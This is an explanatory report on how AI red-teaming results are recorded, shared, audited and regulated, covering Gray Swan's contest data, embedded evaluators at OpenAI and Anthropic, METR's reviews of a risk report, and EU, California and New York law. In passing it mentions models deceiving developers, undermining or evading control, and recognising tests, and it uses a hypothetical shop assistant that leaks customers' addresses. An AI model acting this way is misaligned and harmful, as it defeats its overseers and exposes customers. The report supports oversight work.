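Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, and different groups received different parts of the record. Gray Swan gave the complete data to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public got the testing software without the attacks, plus 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba,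 but on no closed model. Researchers can also ask for a test against a private set of 2,679 attacks.

This division gives the most dangerous material to the people who can act on it, but it has two drawbacks. Gray Swan chose the 95 public attacks because they had failed on closed models, so resisting all 95 is little evidence of a closed model's robustness. The remaining risk falls on people who use Qwen, since nobody can update the copies they have already downloaded.

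### Dividing one invented record

The test of the shop's assistant involves every reason for withholding in a mild form. Suppose the developer is fixing the leak that the testers found in conversations about gifts, and the testers have written 50 new conversations to check the fix. The record could be divided like this:

| Field | Developer's staff | Auditor under confidentiality | Public | Reason |
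|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and definition of harm | All | All | All | Anyone can think of wanting a stranger's address |
| Version and safeguards | All | All | Version, dates, and what each safeguard does when it triggers | The filter's exact rules would show attackers what to avoid |
| System prompt | All | All | Its rules about customer data | The rest may be a trade secret, but these rules affect customers |
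| Testers | Names, expertise and contract | Names, expertise and contract | Expertise, type of fee and ties to the developer | Readers can judge skill and independence without names |
| Instructions, time limit and stopping rule | All | All | All | Readers need them and attackers gain almost nothing |
| The 120 opening messages | All | All | Ten examples, and how the team chose the 120 | The full set could enter later models' training data |
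| Transcripts | All, with addresses masked after judging | All, with access to the addresses in the 18 reported leaks | A few, without personal details | Customers' privacy |
| Wording of the gift attack | All, immediately | All | Only that a serious flaw exists, until the fix or a set date | Other people could copy it |
| Judge's rules, error rates and results | All, with each verdict | All, with each verdict | Rules, error rates and totals: 120 conversations, 18 reported leaks, 14 confirmed | The totals mean little without the rules |
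| The 50 new conversations | None until the retest is over | All | Number, how the testers wrote them, and the result | The developer could train the assistant on them |

Four of the 18 reported leaks turned out to be addresses that belonged to no customer. The auditor needs the unmasked addresses to confirm that correction.

For a test about biological weapons, the full threat model, most of the example messages and all transcripts of successful attacks would move out of the public column. The stopping rule, the testers' expertise and the judge's error rates could nearly always stay public. The totals could too, unless attackers could use them to find an unfixed weakness.

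The public version should also list each withheld item and the reason for withholding it. A set date for publishing the gift attack matters because, without one, a developer that never fixed the flaw could keep it secret indefinitely.

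## How can outsiders check what is not published?

The shop publishes only part of its record, and an auditor bound by confidentiality sees almost all of the rest. Readers then have to trust the auditor's report. How much they should trust it depends on what the auditor could examine and whether the developer could change the report.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't show whether the companies with the most capable models deserve trust, because many details are rightly confidential and interpreting them takes expertise that most readers lack. They propose audits in which independent experts use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover much more than red-teaming, including computer security,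 how a company makes safety decisions, and models it uses only internally. The proposal also gives external auditors a much larger role than ABOUT ML did, which suggested that they skim a list of questions.

### Auditing one exercise

Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods. For the shop's customer-service assistant, the process could have six steps.

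The auditor first establishes exactly what the developer claims. "In 120 conversations with this version, with the filter on, testers obtained 14 real addresses" is specific enough to audit, unlike "we red-teamed the assistant and customer data is safe", which no transcript could contradict. The auditor also asks how the developer used the figure. If the developer launched the assistant because of it, the audit should cover whether the developer had set a limit beforehand. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also be able to define their own criteria, so this auditor might ask about telephone numbers, which the testers never tried to get.

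Next, the auditor obtains the record, along with evidence that it is complete. The team should hand over 129 transcripts, including 9 practice conversations. The auditor can compare this total with the number of conversations that the assistant's server logged from the testers' accounts. If the server logged 141, someone must explain the 12 missing transcripts.

The auditor then checks the claim against the transcripts. For each of the 18 leaks that the team first reported, they look up the address in the customer database, and so find the four addresses that the assistant made up. They also pick transcripts at random and check that the total counts each one correctly, which can reveal leaks the team left out. In a large exercise, a fairly small sample will catch widespread errors, but it would almost certainly miss a single doctored transcript among thousands. If the team has miscounted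 5 per cent of the transcripts, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

An auditor can check the judge by re-scoring a sample of the answers. The auditor can read all 120 of the shop's conversations, but suppose an automated exercise made 5,000 attacks and the judge flagged 750 as successful, a rate of 15 per cent. The auditor asks people to re-score 100 of the flagged answers and 200 of the others without seeing the judge's verdicts. They confirm 78 of the flagged answers and find 4 successes among the others. At those rates, there would be 585 real successes among the 750 flagged answers and another 85 among the remaining 4,250, so the estimated success rate is 13.4 per cent. The figure of 85 is very uncertain, because finding 4 in 200 is consistent with anywhere from about 23 to about 214 missed successes. An auditor who re-scored only the flagged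 answers would have found none of these missed successes.

In the fifth step, the auditor reruns some tests. The auditor resends the team's opening messages to the archived version to check whether the team reported what happened, and sends new messages of the same kind to check whether the weakness extends beyond the team's wording. If the auditor resends all 120 original messages, 9 or 19 real leaks instead of 14 would be ordinary variation. If there are none, the developer has probably changed the system or trained it on those messages. An auditor without access to the original version has to skip the repeats and say so.

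The last step is the report, for which Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company can correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. Readers can better judge whether it did if they see what changed. When Anthropic was revising a risk report from February 2026, METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences.

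An audit report should also state when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days, so they want findings to come with the explicit conditions they depend on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The shop's auditor could write that the result holds until the developer changes the model, the system prompt or the filter. Automated monitoring could then alert readers to a change, while auditors would return for a new release or a serious incident.

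### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can endorse the same claim based on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole. The last column of this table applies the levels to the shop.

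| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the shop's auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI | If the developer's records are genuine, testers obtained 14 real addresses in 120 conversations |
| AAL-2 | Recommended near-term goal for the leading companies | The figure also agrees with internal records and staff interviews, and the developer took it into account before launch |
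| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The same, with fewer assumptions and across all the developer's relevant systems |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters, for example by hiding a worse exercise |

For red-teaming, the main weakness at AAL-1 is selective reporting. A company could run five exercises and give the auditor a complete and accurate record of only the most flattering one. An auditor who can ask staff what else they ran, and see how much computing power they used, is more likely to notice the omission.

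The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, so an audit at a high level could show with little doubt that a system is dangerous. The levels are still a proposal. The paper has 48 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for AI companies and would presumably do more of this work if companies adopted the plan. These authors know the practical obstacles well, but they are not neutral about whether more auditors are needed.

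### Access to the model, to information and for long enough

An auditor's conclusions also depend on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The scheme was designed for tests of model capabilities, but most of it fits red-teaming.

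Access to the model ranges from none before release to complete. Evaluators with no early access have to test the commercial product, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and limits on use may prevent them from running enough tests. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also let them test a version that doesn't refuse, or test with the filters off.

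Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This can save many attempts when harmful answers are rare, because evaluators may see from the probabilities after a few tries that the model came close to complying. White-box access is complete, so evaluators can read the model's internal activity and train the model further to test how easily someone could undo its safety training.

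Information can include the training data, the way the company deploys the model, the results of its own tests, and details of its safeguards. Time before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels:

| Access level | Model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with little risk of severe harm |
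| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A much more capable model, or a release decision that depends on the test |

These levels describe what the evaluator receives, while the AALs describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves. An auditor with white-box access could still be unable to say whether the company had hidden an exercise. An auditor checking the shop's figure needs transcripts and server logs far more than the model's internal activity. For red-teaming, the information column probably matters more than the model column.

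Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak ways around a safeguard, and people who work for several developers could carry one company's methods to another. Even word probabilities can help somebody work out a model's size. Staff also have to spend time supervising visitors. Charnock and colleagues propose measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, rooms where auditors read documents on site, logs of every file they open, and a staff member who coordinates the visit. They think these measures can probably deal with the problems, though some newer technical measures, such as software that lets evaluators analyse data without seeing it, are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

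### AEF-1 and the conditions of a test

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but note that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluation needs each kind of access. A developer and an evaluator can therefore disagree about what is sufficient and both claim to follow the standard. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, so evaluators helped write their own standard.

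Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms before the work begins. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks inside the company examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning, a selection of the tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs.

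Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

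A red team could publish the same facts with little effort, and readers would learn a lot from seeing which requests the developer refused. If testers asked for a version without the filter and the developer declined, their finding of no problems applies only to the filtered product. A serious gap in the agreement is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the worst behaviour appears in one of those models, the committee will read about it in the unredacted report, but the public won't.

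### Evaluators inside the companies

Transluce's staff are "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and use some of its internal systems. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models work against their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, but by then a company may have used the model internally for months. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

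Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like" access, and compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. It also quotes the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

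Anthropic has also brought in the consulting company Accenture, whose work includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. This is one of the current arrangements closest to the subject of ABOUT ML's one question about attacks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

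OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. Besides Transluce, they are:

- Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check claims such as that neither strong tests nor red-teaming can get a model to undermine its developer's control.
- METR, which will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest training run of this kind so far, and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring.
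- Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

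### Who can change or stop a report?

The terms of these arrangements differ most in what the developer can do to the finished report.

| Work | Can the developer block the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator still disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | Any part | METR stated that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's high-access work at Anthropic | No | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
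| Transluce at OpenAI | Only results about internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Refused requests for access, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No, but findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals or a refused confirmation limit the conclusions |

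OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before others can exploit it, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The delay could also postpone bad news until after a product launch, so assessors should publish the length of any delay and the reason for it.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. That improves on the terms of the October review. But a company without a veto can still remove most of the evidence, as METR's first high-access assessment showed.

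*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, reasoning that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

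A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the MPs the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. So even a parliamentary committee could not check METR's work. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is a little better because the Foundation's committee receives the full report, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

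Commercial secrecy should be a weaker reason for withholding red-teaming records, because a record of attacks on a chatbot contains few secrets about how to train a better one. A developer who redacted most of the record would need to give a different reason, such as an unfixed flaw.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how much an evaluator can learn from a company's documents alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that its models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. The report is unusually easy to audit because it divides its argument into numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch certain kinds of harmful behaviour. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic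 believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. METR agreed to do it before the October access arrangements, and the reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report. They could check whether the evidence described in the report supported its claims, but they couldn't trace those claims to the underlying transcripts or rerun a test. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and didn't change any conclusions.

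Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or on training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

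The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell how much the examples should have changed the reviewers' minds, but it shows that redactions can make a safeguard look better even when each one has a legitimate reason.

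"METR agrees that risk is low" is a poor summary of the review because it leaves out why the risk is low. Low risk that depends mostly on a model's limited abilities could disappear with the next model, while low risk that comes from strong safeguards might last longer. A red-teaming report that finds no harmful output is just as ambiguous unless it shows that the model knew the answers.

About two weeks later, METR published a review of another section of the same report, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data as well as the private version. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what the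 extra access contributed.

### Can evaluators who depend on the developer be independent?

Every evaluator in these arrangements needs the developer's permission to work, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process. That process included an option for companies to leave silently, which means readers see only the companies that were willing to stay.

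A second kind of dependence is financial. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce meets the financial part of this requirement by refusing payment. Accenture's position is more complicated, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, though he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

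Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't choose a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want new ways to pay for audits, and a body like the US overseer of company auditors that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They point out that financial auditors also work with confidential material from the companies they check. The comparison is reasonable, but financial auditors have agreed accounting rules and a regulator, and AI evaluators had neither when the paper appeared.

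Evaluators' right to describe the limits on their own work is a simpler protection that already exists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. It lets readers distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "OpenAI did not let us look", though it can't restore the missing evidence. Evaluators still have to be willing to use the right against a company whose cooperation they will need for later work.

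### Is six weeks enough?

Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A team with so little time can run tests it has already prepared, but it can hardly design new ones, find errors in them and try again. It is therefore likely to miss dangers. It can also overstate a danger, because it has no time to check whether an alarming answer was wrong or a fluke.

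The embedded pilots are much longer, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. Transluce's six weeks start in early December and include Christmas and New Year, and the staff have to learn unfamiliar systems first. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

How much time an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. A small team could probably trace and re-score the shop's 120 conversations in a week. Finding out whether a skilled attacker could get past a new model's safeguards might take months, and the developer would resist delaying a release for that long. One solution is to audit the record quickly before release and continue the search for new attacks afterwards, as long as the first report makes clear which part is unfinished.

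### Is there anything to verify yet?

Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators do ordinary science by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

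Cotra expects public evidence to help competing companies learn from one another, since private sharing between them is difficult, and to bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress. It would also let people assess the evaluators, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. She wants readers to be able to judge the difficult scientific questions themselves and to have to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying. METR's heavily redacted November assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra admits that perfect openness is impossible, and that an earlier METR investigation she worked on described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

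Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic about auditing than Cotra, but they accept that the two highest assurance levels need more research and trial audits before anyone can use them. The two positions conflict less over red-teaming than over loss of control, because many red-teaming claims are already precise. For example, an auditor can check a count of 14 leaks in 120 conversations without any advance in the science of AI. The claim that a model's safeguards are adequate is closer to those that worry Cotra, because it depends on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can confirm what the red team did and how hard it searched, but whether the safeguards are adequate remains a matter of judgement.

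## What does the law require developers to record and disclose?

METR and Transluce can examine developers' records only because the developers agreed. Laws in the European Union, California and New York make some disclosure mandatory, but they cover only the most advanced foundation models, and the two state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks. The EU requires developers to document their adversarial testing, a term that includes red-teaming, and to make the documentation available to regulators. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will too from January 2027. None of the three statutes expressly requires records that would let someone else rerun a test. New York's legislature approved such a requirement in 2025, but the final version of the law omits it.

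The shop's customer-service assistant almost certainly falls outside all the rules described below, because its developer probably hasn't trained a large enough model and a leaked address is far from catastrophic. Data-protection law may well apply to the leak, but none of the rules below would require the developer to keep the 120 transcripts.

### The EU requires documentation for regulators

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable foundation models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, adds that testing should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that it can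 be internal or independent, so a company could do all its red-teaming in-house.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to describe its architecture, training data and computing power, among other things. Providers of models with systemic risk must add detailed descriptions of:

- their evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria and metrics, and how they identify limitations
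- where applicable, the measures they took to conduct internal or external adversarial testing, and adaptations of the model such as fine-tuning
- where applicable, how the system's software components fit together

The annex's item on adversarial testing covers the measures for conducting the tests but doesn't mention their results. A provider could describe its red team's size, budget and schedule at length and say little about which attacks worked. Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, so the better reading is that red-teaming results belong with the other evaluation results, but the annex doesn't state this explicitly. It also doesn't mention the number of attempts, the judge or the stopping rule, and it sets no retention period.

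A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documentation that all providers need, and its safety and security chapter covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as OpenAI's o3. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide on an information website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, companies that sign must write a safety framework before releasing a model. The framework sets out what triggers an evaluation, the categories of risk, the planned safeguards and who is responsible for what. The companies then analyse the risks, using adversarial testing among other methods, and must judge whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.

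### The 2026 delay does not cover these duties

The EU amended the act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation moved many deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The regulation did not change the core duties of general-purpose model providers, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Providers therefore had to document their red-teaming for a year before the Commission could fine them for not doing so.

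The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and this ban may make red-teaming records more important. According to its recitals, the ban extends to systems built for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator could use a red team's record of repeated successful attacks to show that the outcome is reproducible. A provider could use a record of failed attacks, and of retests after each fix, to show that its safeguards work. The recitals also provide that the ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, where national law allows it.

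### What the Commission can examine

The documentation is for the AI Office and national authorities. Neither Article 55 nor Annex XI requires providers to publish it, and the act's confidentiality rules protect what regulators receive. Outside researchers who doubt a model report can't request this documentation.

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In July 2026, it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure. The Commission can request access to the API, the weights, the source code, or the servers that run the model, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can request up to "all levels of access granted to employees", which is more than OpenAI's embedded assessors have received.

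The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access. This could keep the test prompts from the provider, which private evaluators such as Gray Swan can't do with a closed model. But it also removes the provider's logs as an independent check on what the testers did, so the Commission's experts would need to keep a complete record of their own.

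When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider their contracts with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider the existing arrangements of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The provider can object to an expert on grounds such as a lack of independence, but the regulation doesn't give it a veto.

Under Article 101 of the act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access to the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

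### California requires published summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who train foundation models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold, so some models fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

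A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A model card with this information is enough. Giving outside testers early access doesn't require a report, because the act doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment.

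The act's transparency provisions don't mention red-teaming or adversarial testing. Developers must do any red-teaming they promise in their own frameworks, because failing to follow the framework is a violation, but how much they must do depends on what they promise. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of what red teams look for. It covers only foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

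A summary can meet these requirements and still give a reader little information. For example, Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards would probably count as a summary of a result. The act doesn't require a developer to publish how long the search lasted or how many attempts it involved.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement covers only what a developer wrote into a document and then removed, so it doesn't require anyone to keep test records, such as red-teaming transcripts, that were never part of the document.

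The gap matters because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An investigator who suspected a clean result was misleading would want records of both the failed and successful attacks, but the developer might already have deleted them.

The state government receives slightly more information than the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a dangerous finding from red-teaming will seldom qualify. Most of the incidents listed in the law involve actual harm, and the category for models that deceive their developer excludes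 deception during a test designed to provoke it.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. It applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

### New York dropped its replication clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with much stricter rules on test records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed that June, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their risk assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

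The clause required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and only for tests used in an assessment that the act or their own safety protocol required. A company could have left an embarrassing exercise out of the assessment and kept no record of it. The act also gave outsiders no right to see the records, though an auditor whom the company let in would have had some to examine. State officials could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the safety protocol, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail, but the act gave them no similar right to the test results.

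The enacted law no longer contains the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the whole article with one that closely follows California's law. The new article has the same thresholds, transparency report summaries and five-year rule for redacted information, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

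Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was describing the whole bill, but her criticism fits the replication clause well. The clause didn't define "sufficient detail", and nobody can exactly replicate a search in which people improvised. The legislature could have listed what to record, such as the model version, the transcripts and the judge's rules. Removing the clause made the law easier to follow, but nothing replaced it.

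The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

Some of these requirements could still change, because the amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could require more detail about tests, though the act doesn't mention new record-keeping duties. A separate bill, in committee since May 2026 according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. If those standards covered red-teaming, a company could no longer limit its red-teaming duties by promising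 little in its framework.

### Federal rules

In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report red-teaming results to the Department of Commerce. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and then issued another, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. As of late 2026, Congress had not restored a federal duty to report red-teaming results, though bills on frontier AI were pending.

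### Do the rules specify what a record should contain?

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report by Howell and Ifayemi for the Partnership on AI, compared eight policy frameworks, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers and NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. The frameworks often named documents, such as technical documentation and incident reports, but most gave little detail about what to put in them. According to the Partnership on AI's comparison table, Biden's order and the G7 code both called for red-teaming results but didn't list what those results should include.

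This finding is now only partly true. California and New York list the contents of a transparency report, down to the languages a model supports, and the EU's code describes what belongs in a safety framework. But none of the three statutes mentions the number of attempts, the testers' instructions or the judge's error rate, which a reader needs to interpret an attack success rate. STREAM is far more specific, although it is voluntary and was written for another kind of test.

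Howell and Ifayemi, who built on ABOUT ML's documentation work, expected that more detailed rules might conflict with one another, and warned against resolving such differences by agreeing on a "lowest common denominator". New York did roughly that with test records. Its law now matches California's because it dropped the stricter requirement, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both but gives auditors less information.

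A technical standard could supply the missing detail, but the one NIST has proposed is unlikely to. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a "zero draft", an early text that NIST writes with public input for standards bodies. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, before writing a full draft. The draft would then go to the committee that represents the United States in the international bodies ISO and IEC, which could use, change or decline it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and NIST expects to have no more influence over it than an ordinary contributor.

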